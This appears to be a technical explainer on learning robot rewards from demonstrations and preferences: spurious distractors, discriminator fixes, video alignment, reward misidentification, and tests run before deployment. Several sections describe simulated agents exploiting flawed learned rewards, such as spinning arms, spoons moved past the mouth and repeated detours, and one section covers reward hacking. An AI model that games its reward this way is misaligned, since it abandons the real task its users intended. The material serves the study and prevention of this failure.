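| Last image | Agent gets the cup 5% of the time | Agent gets the cup 95% of the time |
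|---|---|---|
| Cup, lamp on | 3.56 | 1.03 |
| Cup, lamp off | 1.57 | 0.18 |
| No cup, lamp on | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| No cup, lamp off | 0.01 | 0.18 |

At first the cup affects the reward most. Once the agent succeeds as often as the demonstrators, having the cup no longer distinguishes them, so only the lamp affects the reward. Żołna and colleagues similarly describe how the relevant features become less useful to the discriminator as the agent improves, so it has to rely more on spurious ones.

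An ideal discriminator would partly correct itself, because getting the cup would earn reward again as soon as the agent started missing it. The damage is worse when a distractor separates the demonstrations from the agent's attempts almost perfectly. If the lamp were on in 99% of the demonstrations and 1% of the agent's attempts, a beginner that got the cup with the lamp off would earn only 0.18, compared with 3.0 if the lamp were on equally often in both. With few demonstrations and thousands of pixels, a network can often find a distractor like this, and the agent's reward is then close to zero whatever it does.

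Żołna and colleagues tested this extreme case by fixing the reward at 1 for every demonstration image and 0 for every image from the agent. The agent could still learn a little because its memory also contained the demonstrations. It earned about half as much reward as with their own method when the task was to lift a block, and less than 5 out of a possible 200 when two irrelevant blocks were also on the table.

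### Constraining sets

To fix this, they collected images that contain the irrelevant differences but none of the task. The simplest source is the first ten frames of each attempt, which last a second or less, before the demonstrator or the agent has done much. If the discriminator can still tell the demonstrator's frames from the agent's, it must be using something irrelevant, such as the lighting or the colour of the gripper.

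These early frames form two constraining sets, one from the demonstrations and one from the agent. Write G for the ordinary objective above. The new discriminator maximises

G(all frames) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(early frames),

where the accuracy is measured on an equal mix of early frames from both sets, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. While the discriminator does at least as well as guessing on the early frames, the second term reverses its training there, so it unlearns whatever it was using. The term switches off when accuracy falls below one half. Without that switch, the discriminator could raise its score indefinitely by confidently labelling the early frames the wrong way round.

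The constraint also affects later frames. An irrelevant block usually stays where it started, so a discriminator that recognises its position in frame 100 would also recognise it in frame 5. But the height of the block that the robot has to lift changes only once the task is under way.

Żołna and colleagues also end an attempt early if the discriminator's score exceeds the median for that attempt for ten steps in a row, which tends to happen when the agent is succeeding. The agent's data then contain few successes, so the discriminator can still use success to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's attempts. In the table above, this would keep the rewards closer to the first column even after the agent had learned to get the cup. A fixed time limit can also work, but the best limit varies by task.

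### The block-lifting test

For each task, people steered the simulated arm through 100 demonstrations. The true reward, which the agent never received, was 1 for each step, out of 200, in which the task was complete. The baseline was GAIL with early stopping, which is the full method without the constraining sets. The table shows the best average reward within the first 12 hours of training. Image augmentation means randomly cropping, rotating and recolouring the discriminator's input images.

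| Task | Image augmentation | Baseline | With constraining sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Yes | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift a block | No | about 115 | about 165 |
| Lift a block, two irrelevant blocks present | Yes | about 30 | about 180 |
| Lift a block, two irrelevant blocks present | No | about 5 | about 10 |

With augmentation, the constraining sets made little difference without the irrelevant blocks, but when the blocks were present, they took the agent from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. The sets had almost no effect without augmentation, which suggests that a discriminator trained that way can still recognise individual demonstrations by features that the early frames don't expose.

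The baseline discriminator reached perfect accuracy with the extra blocks. Żołna and colleagues attribute this to memorising the 100 starting arrangements, and two of their checks support this. In the first, they started the agent's training attempts from arrangements copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the arrangement to recognise the agent's attempts. The baseline did much better, even though they evaluated it on new arrangements. In the second, they tested the discriminator on 25 demonstrations it had never seen. The baseline discriminator scored its training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it classified real demonstrations as the agent's attempts. The discriminator trained with constraining sets scored both groups about the same.

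General-purpose regularisation can't easily solve this problem, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to assess the lifting. Limiting its capacity still helped. On the version with extra blocks, a small discriminator on top of a random, untrained image network, combined with early stopping, did better than copying the demonstrators' actions but worse than the full method.

The researchers also changed the gripper's colour between the demonstrations and the agent's training. The baseline got worse at lifting, while the version with constraining sets scored higher than the human demonstrators. In a harder test with both the new colour and the extra blocks, constraining sets made of images from a random policy worked about as well as those made of early frames.

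Unlike the invariance penalty when applied to a discriminator, this method doesn't require the demonstrators to differ from one another, so all 100 demonstrations could come from one person in one room. It assumes that irrelevant differences between the demonstrations and the agent's attempts are visible at the start, or under random behaviour. A habit such as going round the left side of the table shows up only later, when the arm is already moving, so the constraining sets would leave it in the reward.

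### Using demonstrations of other tasks

In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) give the discriminator a harder problem. It receives a demonstration of a task, along with a state and an action, and estimates whether an expert at that task produced that state and action. The positive examples are expert behaviour from the same task, and the negative examples are expert behaviour from other tasks and the agent's own attempts.

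In the kitchen example, someone could add demonstrations of opening a drawer and wiping the table as a second group of negative examples. If the lamp is on in all the demonstrations, it doesn't help distinguish fetching a cup from opening a drawer. But it may still distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's attempts, so adding the second group leaves part of the original problem unsolved.

The other half of their reward deals with states far from anything in the demonstrations, where a discriminator gives little guidance. A second network learns p(s), an estimate of how many steps it takes to get from state s to the nearest demonstrated state. It is trained to make p as large as possible on the agent's states, subject to two constraints:

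p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ for every step the agent has taken, and p(s) = 0 for every demonstrated state.

If the agent has got from some state to a demonstrated one in three steps, p there can be at most 3ζ. Maximising p pushes it up to the limit that the shortest known path sets. The full reward is

R = d(sₜ, aₜ) + λ[p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)],

where d is the discriminator's output. Liu and Zhang used λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, so each step towards the demonstrated states earns about 0.1. Over a whole attempt, the second term adds up to λ[p(s₀) − p(s_T)], which depends only on the first and last states. The agent therefore can't collect more by repeatedly moving away and coming back.

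However, this term preserves habits that all the demonstrators share. If every demonstrator goes left, the states along the left route all have p = 0, and the agent earns reward for approaching that route.

The method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, given 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. The best baseline, which copied actions directly, averaged 40.7%, and GAIL averaged 35.9%. When Liu and Zhang removed the demonstrations of related tasks, performance in most environments fell to about the level of the distance term alone, so the discriminator's contribution came mainly from those demonstrations. The advantage over simpler methods was much smaller with 200 demonstrations of the target task.

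Seven of the tasks included distractor objects of varying shape and position, but the results give little evidence about whether the learned reward ignores them. The networks received object positions instead of images, and the listed inputs cover only the table, the one or two objects on it, the goal and the gripper, so the distractors may not have been in the discriminator's input. Liu and Zhang also point out that the reward is trained alongside the policy and cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch.

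The method needs varied tasks more than varied demonstrators. In block stacking, performance improved when the number of other tasks rose from two to four but hardly changed from four to eight. The related demonstrations must also come from the same robot in the same kind of environment.

### Aligning videos in time

Another approach is to find what the demonstrations have in common at corresponding moments. One person may take five seconds to fetch a cup and another ten, by different routes, but both approach the cup, grasp it and bring it back. A network that can match these moments across videos has learned something about progress on the task.

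An earlier method, time-contrastive networks, trained an image network to give neighbouring frames of a video similar representations and distant frames different ones. Its single-camera version doesn't directly compare one demonstrator's video with another's. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) added that comparison so that a robot could learn from demonstrators with different bodies. It used temporal cycle-consistency, a 2019 technique for aligning videos.

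The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, its embedding. Let uₜ be the embedding of frame t in one video and vₖ that of frame k in another. Training repeats these steps for many pairs of videos:

1. Find the match for uₜ in the second video. The match is a weighted average ṽ = Σ αₖvₖ, where αₖ is proportional to exp(−‖uₜ − vₖ‖²), so similar frames count most.
2. Go back to the first video. Give each of its frames k a weight βₖ proportional to exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²).
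3. Compute the average frame number under those weights, μ = Σ βₖk.
4. Adjust the network to reduce (μ − t)², the squared distance between where the cycle ended and where it started.

If the embedding encoded only the state of a lamp that never changes, every frame would match every other equally well. In a video with frames numbered 0 to 100, μ would always be 50, and the average loss would be 850. An embedding that tracks progress can bring the loss close to zero.

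Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) explain in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* that alignment favours features that are common to most videos and occur in a consistent order. The routes of A and B are not common to most videos. Halfway to the cup, A is on the left and B is on the right, so including their sideways position makes the two halfway frames harder to match. Training therefore favours suppressing it. If everyone went left, sideways position would help with the alignment and would probably be kept.

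A feature can also meet both conditions and still be irrelevant to the goal. If a timer on the counter counts down in every recording, the network could align the videos perfectly by reading the timer.

After training, the reward is the distance to the goal in the embedding:

r(s) = −(1/κ)‖φ(s) − g‖²,

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations, and κ is a scaling constant set from the distance at the start of a demonstration. The reward rises as the scene comes to look, in the network's terms, like the end of a demonstration. Unlike a discriminator's output, it stays fixed while the policy learns.

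### What alignment leaves in the embedding

The alignment loss doesn't train the network to represent the lamp, but it doesn't train it to ignore the lamp either. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding has the value a throughout the first video and b throughout the second. It adds the same (a − b)² to every squared distance between their frames, which cancels when the weights are normalised. So the loss doesn't depend on a or b. Zakka and colleagues started from a network already trained to classify photographs, which is likely to represent many such details.

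The lamp coordinate does affect the reward. Suppose it equals c when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. If the lamp is on at the end of 90% of the demonstrations, that coordinate of g is 0.9c. Before scaling, it then lowers the reward by 0.01c² for an image with the lamp on and by 0.81c² for one with the lamp off. As with pooled features, the reward favours the lamp state that most demonstrations end in. This affects behaviour only if the robot can reach the switch, as with the lamp over the table in the previous section.

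Zakka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. The four agents were sticks of three lengths and a round gripper with two arms. The long stick could sweep all the blocks together and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper often moved them one at a time and took 111. The researchers trained the reward on 1,000 demonstrations from each of three agents, then used it to train the fourth. They repeated this with each agent as the fourth, and it always learned faster than with rewards from time-contrastive networks, a classifier of final frames or another cross-body method. They report these results as learning curves and give no success rates in the text.

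The bodies varied, but only the positions of the objects changed in the scene. Kumar and colleagues repeated the sweeping task with blocks whose colour, shape and size also varied. With rewards learned from the original scenes, the image-based method succeeded in 35% of attempts with the gripper and 56% with the long stick. Their own method, which hides appearance from the network, succeeded in 58% and 99%. The two methods did about equally well when the scenes looked the same as those used to learn the rewards.

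One method hides appearance by replacing each video frame with a graph of objects. A ready-made detector draws a box around each object, and the reward network receives only the corners of the boxes and the distances between their centres. The network computes an embedding for each object from its own box and its relations to the others, averages the embeddings, and trains with the same alignment loss. The human videos contained objects and goal markers of different colours and shapes. The table shows how often robot arms succeeded with each reward.

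| Task | Aligned images (XIRL) | Aligned object graphs | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marker, simulated | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a cube, simulated | 19% | 83% | 51% |
| Reach a marker, real robot | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Push a cube, real robot | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| Put a peg in a box, real robot | 6% | 53% | 60% |

Kumar and colleagues found that the image-based reward was low even for successful attempts, because the robot's scene was far from the human goal images in the embedding. Leftover appearance features would cause this. The comparison favours the graphs somewhat, because the simulator supplied the objects' true locations during policy training. The real-robot figures come from 15 trials each, so 60% against 47% is nine successes against seven. The hand-written reward for pushing used only the cube's distance from the goal and did not reward the arm for approaching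 the cube, so it was not hard to improve on.

Graphs remove colour and texture by design, so the demonstrations don't need to vary in those respects. They keep position, including the route and the location of any irrelevant object that the detector finds. The method still relies on variety among the videos to rule out those features.

### Learning from mistakes

Both alignment methods assume that every video shows the same task done successfully. They define the goal as the average of the videos' final frames, so failed attempts would shift it towards failure. If more than half of the videos ended in failure, the average would be closer to failure than to success, and the reward would favour failing. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) extends the approach to collections that include failed attempts.

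Mistakes in demonstrations can also help distinguish progress from elapsed time. In a smooth demonstration the two rise together, so any timer in the video is a good substitute for progress. If the robot drops the cup, progress falls while the timer keeps running. Some methods instead create examples of falling progress by playing demonstrations backwards. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, object that reversed videos can be physically implausible and may not resemble real mistakes. Reversal also makes the timer run backwards, so the timer still tracks progress.

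Wang and colleagues released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with labels for each stage of the task and for the frames in which something goes wrong. All the recordings end in success, but 263 contain a mistake followed by a recovery. The target for training rises steadily through each stage. During a mistake it falls by

β = min(α, v/L)

per frame, where α is the rate at which it had been rising, v its value when the mistake began and L the mistake's length in frames. It then rises again, at a rate that brings it to the planned value by the end of the stage. For example, if progress was at 0.4 and rising by 0.01 per frame, a 20-frame mistake would lower it to 0.2. The size of the drop reflects how long the mistake lasted, not how much work it undid.

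Their model combines the current images with a memory of earlier ones and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. A single image can fit two stages. For example, a parcel that has just been turned over may look like one that never needed turning. Averaging the two possibilities would give a level that fits neither, so the model picks the probability peak closest to its previous estimate.

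The comparison was with SARM, an earlier progress model that they trained on the same targets. Progress runs from 0 to 1.

| Task | Test recordings with a mistake | Average error, new model | Average error, SARM | Rank correlation, new model | Rank correlation, SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | 25 of 120 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

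The clearest gain is on the task with almost no mistakes. On bottles, the new model had a slightly lower average error and much smoother estimates, but SARM was better at ordering the moments of a recording. The bottle test supports the way the model chooses a peak, since taking the median of the predicted distribution instead raised the average error from 0.033 to 0.060. These scores average over whole recordings, and mistakes account for only about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle data, so a model could score well while handling mistakes badly. Wang and colleagues have not yet used the estimates to train a policy.

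They trained separate models for familiar tasks, but much recent work aims for a single reward model that covers many tasks. These systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to score a robot's progress from its camera images and a written instruction. According to Wang and colleagues, RoboReward and Large Reward Models score progress on a wide range of tasks, and Robometer also learns by comparing attempts, including unsuccessful ones. They caution that scores from vision-language models can be unreliable for subtle changes, and that coarse scoring scales can hide small improvements.

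The user may give such a model only an instruction or a few examples, so much of the necessary variety has to come from its training on other scenes and tasks. Accurate scores on ordinary recordings don't show that the model ignores a distractor, because the distractor may behave the same way in all of them. A more direct test is to score the same attempt with the lamp on and with it off, and check whether the score changes.

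## What happens when a policy optimises a reward that includes a distractor

The pooled fit gave reaching the cup a weight of 2.94 and each visit to the left side of the table a weight of 1.52. The weight on left-side visits did no harm while the robot imitated its demonstrators, but reinforcement learning may find behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

Every trajectory used to fit the reward contained at most one visit to the left side. If the robot can leave the left side and come back, ten visits without the cup score 15.2, compared with 4.5 for one visit and the cup. Three visits without the cup already score higher than the demonstrated behaviour. If fetching the cup takes as long as two visits, the robot gets more reward by never fetching it. If fetching is much quicker than that, the best plan is to go back and forth until time has almost run out and then fetch the cup, which a test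 that only checked for the cup would count as a success.

Overoptimisation means pursuing a learned reward so far that its value keeps rising while the true reward falls. With a distractor, it happens in these steps:

1. The fit gives the distractor a small weight. This is harmless on the training data, where the distractor varies little.
2. While practising, the policy finds that it can increase the distractor, and the learned reward rises.
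3. Further training takes the policy to states where the distractor is extreme. The reward model has no data there, so its scores are extrapolations that nobody has checked.
4. The policy treats those scores as real and gives up parts of the task to get more of them.

The demonstrations determine only the difference in reward between no visits and one. The score of 15.2 comes from assuming that every further visit adds the same reward. If the engineer had recorded the left side as a yes/no feature, extra visits would have added nothing, and the worst outcome would have been one unnecessary detour. A neural network has neither assumption built in, so its score for ten visits could be almost anything.

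Shrinking the distractor's weight delays the problem. In the example with A, B and C, a strong invariance penalty reduced the weight on the left side to about 0.04. A robot would then need about 74 visits to the left side to earn as much reward as the cup gives, which is too many for a short task but possible for a robot that runs all day.

Including trajectories with repeated visits in the fit works better. If trajectories with zero to ten visits are equally available, matching the demonstrators' average of 0.82 gives the left side a weight of −0.80, because choosing among them at random would average five visits. The robot stops circling, but it now avoids the left side for no good reason. Classical IRL makes this kind of correction automatically because it solves for the best policy after each change to the reward. If that policy circles, the model's average number of visits rises and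 the next update lowers the weight.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this failure in simulated robots. Their rewards came from preferences between trajectories, not from demonstrations alone. The model of a preference is

P(τ_B preferred to τ_A) = exp(r(τ_B)) / [exp(r(τ_A)) + exp(r(τ_B))],

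which is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories available. The learner also sees bad attempts, so it has more information than one that sees only good demonstrations.

The tasks were to reach a target with a two-jointed arm, feed a patient with a spoon, and scratch an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and replaced varying proportions of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 trajectories of mixed quality. They then used the true reward to label the better trajectory in every pair, which produced 52,326 correct labels from only 324 trajectories. A neural network learned a reward from these labels, and a new policy was trained on that reward for a million steps.

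| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Test accuracy is the proportion of 1,770 new comparisons that the reward ranked correctly. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for this combination of low test error and poor behaviour after optimisation.

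Poorly trained policies could have had the same success rates, so the researchers scored both sets of policies with the learned rewards. On reaching, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0, while the much more successful policy scored only 3.4. The scores were 277 and 124 on feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 on scratching. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned rewards successfully, and the problem was in the rewards themselves.

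In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. States with high speed happened to have slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network learned a slight positive slope for speed. Spinning raised speed far beyond anything in that data. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm at the target, but it ranked a folded arm that spun above both. The network also rewarded one motor command that it should have penalised and had the wrong sign for one component of the distance to the target.

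In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth falls along with the distance. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling, below zero, once the spoon passes the mouth. This mistake differs from rewarding a distractor because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant to the goal, so a perfect method for selecting features would keep it.

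Removing the distractors confirmed the difference between the two tasks. Performance on reaching improved greatly when the researchers removed all of them, and it got worse almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them did not help on feeding. Scratching still failed without distractors, and also with more data and larger networks. It improved greatly only when the researchers added a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network's inputs already included the measurements needed to determine this, but the network had not learned that scratching requires contact, movement and limited force together.

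More comparisons helped on some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set. Success at reaching rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, and the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7, even though test accuracy improved from 93.9% to 96.6%. Small labelling errors also led to worse policies, even when accuracy was high. Some rewards learned from labels with errors reached 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons but produced worse policies than rewards that reached 98.5%.

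The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they trained a discriminator to estimate how far the policy had strayed from the training data and subtracted a penalty for straying. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the discriminator as well. In the second, they repeatedly collected trajectories from the current policy, labelled them and continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policy still performed poorly. They call the second test preliminary, but it suggests that adding the policy's own attempts to the data may work less well for a neural network than for the two weights in the cup example.

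A running task with the HalfCheetah robot was an exception. With the full set of comparisons, the better policy scored 816 under the learned reward and the policy trained on that reward scored 191, so the failure in this case was in the policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

Later studies have found similar failures in new tasks. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with deliberate spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In the training data, the agent usually goes straight to the goal and stops there, so still water predicts success. A policy that optimises for still water can earn reward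 by stopping anywhere, without reaching the goal. In a version with lava, policies trained on a standard preference reward averaged 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs learned the real goal and others the spurious one. An average over runs can therefore hide complete failures.

### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

Many reward-learning methods train a policy and a reward together, and researchers often report only how well that policy performs. The policy's success does not prove that the final reward describes the task. Early versions of the reward may have taught the policy most of what it knows, and the final version may only need to keep it there. (This is easiest to see with a discriminator, whose reward changes as the policy improves.)

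*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests rewards learned from preferences by freezing them and training new policies on them from scratch. One of the tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. Giving the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons improved its performance, but policies trained afterwards on the frozen reward performed worse. With the longest training, almost all the comparisons involved good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model had too little data on how a robot gets from bad running to good, which a new policy has to learn first.

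Another experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely went outside, so the networks had little data from there and sometimes gave an outside state a very high reward by accident. Some new policies went to such a state and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks trained on different samples of the data fixed this, because each network gave mistakenly high rewards to different states. Averaging would not fix the weight on the left side of the table, because every sample of the demonstrations contains the same habit.

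The problem also affects rewards learned from demonstrations. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that modern IRL methods often produce rewards that train policies far weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. To save computation, these methods improve the policy only slightly between reward updates, so they lose the automatic correction that classical IRL gets from solving for the best policy each time. *EvIL* got better results by averaging several reward models, resetting the policy at random during training and using a more stable training objective.

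### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

The objective in *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures whether training on a reward makes the policy act more like the demonstrators, rather than how probable the reward makes the demonstrations. Let ψ be the parameters of the reward network and θ those of the policy. Each round has three steps.

1. Run the policy, score its behaviour with the current reward, and update the policy in the direction that makes high-scoring actions more likely: θ′ = θ + α E[G_ψ ∇ log π_θ(a|s)]. Here G_ψ is the discounted learned reward that follows action a, and α is the step size.
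2. Compare the updated policy's actions with the demonstrators' actions in the states that the demonstrators visited: L(ψ) = E_demos[(π_θ′(s) − a)²].
3. Change ψ to reduce L. Because θ′ depends on ψ through the first step, the chain rule gives dL/dψ = (∂L/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂ψ).

Suppose training on the cup reward makes the robot turn back towards the left side when the demonstrators head for the cup. The error in the second step rises, and the third step lowers the weight that caused the turn. The policy's exploration also affects the reward update, so the reward has to give useful guidance in places the demonstrators never visited.

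The researchers first tested this with an agent that moves across a plane to a goal in the centre. Four demonstrations formed an X. Adversarial IRL learned a reward that was high along the four paths and low everywhere else, while BC-IRL learned one that rose smoothly towards the goal from every direction. They then trained new policies from starting points outside the demonstrated ones. The average squared final distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL, 0.53 with adversarial IRL and 0.36 with exact maximum-entropy IRL. With three times as much training, the figure for the adversarial reward fell to 0.08. Its highest values were still close to the goal, so its main fault was that it made the goal hard to find.

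The researchers ran a harder test with a simulated robot arm. It learned from 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube 0.2 metres wide, and they then drew goals from larger cubes. The table shows success rates for new policies trained on each reward, and for a policy that copied the demonstrators' actions without learning a reward.

| Width of the goal region | BC-IRL | Adversarial IRL | Copied actions |
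|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 m | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 m | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

In the largest region, the adversarial reward did no better than copying. BC-IRL's success rate was more than twice as high, but it varied a lot across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

These tests changed the starting points and goals but included no known distractor, so they do not measure whether BC-IRL ignores one. Its objective does not discourage copying a consistent habit. If every demonstrator goes left once, a policy that matches their actions must also go left once. Szot and colleagues report that, in familiar settings, their rewards preserve any constraints that the experts followed. BC-IRL can therefore discourage circling while keeping the detour. It also works only with policy-learning algorithms whose updates can be differentiated with respect to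 the reward, which rules out soft actor-critic, the algorithm used with the invariance penalty.

### Tests to run before deployment

Held-out data cannot show that a reward is safe to optimise. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that a test set only guarantees accuracy on similar data, and optimising the reward changes the data. Held-out demonstrations from people with the same habits as the original demonstrators are even weaker evidence. Several other tests can detect reliance on a distractor, but each can miss it in some circumstances.

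The most direct test is to change a supposedly irrelevant feature, as with the lamp in the previous section. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, did this in simulated tasks where a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. They then swapped the colours and measured how often a standard preference reward still ranked the correct attempt higher.

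| Task | State inputs, training colours | State inputs, swapped | Image inputs, training colours | Image inputs, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.980 | 0.540 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Push | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| Place | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.460 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.053 |

The image-based reward for pulling scored perfectly before the swap but only 0.053 after it, where guessing would score 0.5, so its choices depended almost entirely on colour. The test also shows that the same correlation can have very different effects on different tasks and inputs. The test misses any feature that nobody thinks to change, and it may miss one that matters only at extreme values, so the kitchen robot's engineer should compare no visits with ten as well as with one.

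The test can also raise false alarms, because a different reward does not always lead to different behaviour. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict the reward in a grid where an agent has to reach a goal block. Since the agent covers the block on arrival, the network had learned to give a reward whenever no goal block was visible. It gave nearly the full reward when the block was removed from the image, and almost none when the agent reached one of two blocks. Yet in a grid with two goal blocks, policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that the learned reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made the goal blocks disappear.

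An engineer who does not know which features to change can look at gradients, which measure how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. Michaud and colleagues used a related method, blurring parts of the screen in the Atari game Seaquest, and found that their reward model relied mostly on the score display. Gradients alone can be misleading because a feature with a small gradient can still have a large effect on the reward if the policy can change that feature enormously. The spinning arm had only a slight gradient for speed, and Tien and colleagues found the cause by also plotting how far each feature ranged during the policy's attempts. In the cup example, the gradient for visits to the left is 1.52. Multiplying it by the range in the demonstrations, which is one visit, gives 1.52, about half the value of the cup, but multiplying it by a range of ten visits gives 15.2.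 The engineer may not know the range a policy will reach until one has trained on the reward. Gradients are also local, so a network can have a zero gradient everywhere in the demonstrations and a large one elsewhere.

One check on a trained policy is to compare its score under the learned reward with the demonstrators' score. The 100 pooled demonstrations average 4.0 under the cup reward, so a policy that scores 15.2 deserves a close look. The check doesn't require knowing the true reward, but a policy that has outperformed imperfect demonstrators also scores higher, so somebody has to watch what it does. The check also doesn't detect distractors that the policy can't push beyond the demonstrated range. A robot that fetches the cup and goes left once in every episode scores 4.5, only slightly above the demonstrators. The size of the gap doesn't reliably show how bad the behaviour is, partly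 because separately learned rewards have different scales. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, the gap between the two policies was smallest for scratching, which had the lowest success rate.

A fourth test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy in a changed environment, as Ovinnikov and colleagues did with altered robot bodies. This tests the reward as the robot will use it, but somebody has to judge the result without relying on the learned reward. A bad result may also come from the policy training. A good result is evidence only about the correlations that the change breaks, so a test in a new kitchen would not reveal the circling if the robot had too little time for a second visit.

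The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct flawed rewards. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction, which a short retraining test would have missed. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the correction, so the robot's later users would need to know this limit.

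The last kind of test measures the distance between two reward functions directly. Simple subtraction does not work, because doubling a reward changes every value but no behaviour, and neither does adding the payments and repayments described earlier for entering and leaving the left side. A 2020 metric called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first removes such payments by replacing the reward R(s, a, s′) with

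R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where γ is the discount factor and S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The distance between the learned reward and the true one depends on where the states come from. We can apply the formula to the cup example by treating the choice of a whole trajectory as a single decision, so that the correction only adds a constant. The distance is then 0.24 if the four original combinations are equally likely, and 0.59 if the number of visits ranges evenly from zero to ten. Tien and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a large reward network with a small one. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the reward's training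 data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC has a deeper problem, because a small distance does not limit how much true reward a policy can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), takes account of how actions change the state. One version replaces each reward with

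E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now the state that action a actually leads to, and V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy would collect from state s. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. The researchers prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Because the calculation uses the transitions of one environment, the result may not hold in a kitchen with a different layout.

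Both metrics compare one reward with another, and the engineer doesn't have the true reward. The metrics are therefore most useful in simulations where the researchers wrote the true reward themselves. An engineer with real demonstrations could still compare rewards fitted separately to each demonstrator. Over the four original combinations, the EPIC distance between A's reward and B's is 0.60, a sign that at least one of them includes something specific to its demonstrator. The distance between A's reward and C's is zero, although both include the left side.

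## When all demonstrators share the same bias

Suppose the task is still only to reach the cup, and A and B each reach it in 95% of attempts and go round the left side of the table in 90%. A maximum-entropy fit to A's demonstrations, to B's, or to the two sets pooled gives the left side a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. That is about three quarters of the weight the fit gives to reaching the cup, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

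A shared bias is a departure from the goal, or a habit unrelated to it, that all the demonstrators have in common. A and B have one, so comparing them cannot remove the resulting weight. The invariance penalty is zero because the pooled fit matches each person's averages exactly. Splitting the reward into shared and personal parts puts the full 2.20 in the shared part. Intersecting the rewards that each person allows caps the weight at half the value of the cup but does not bring it to zero.

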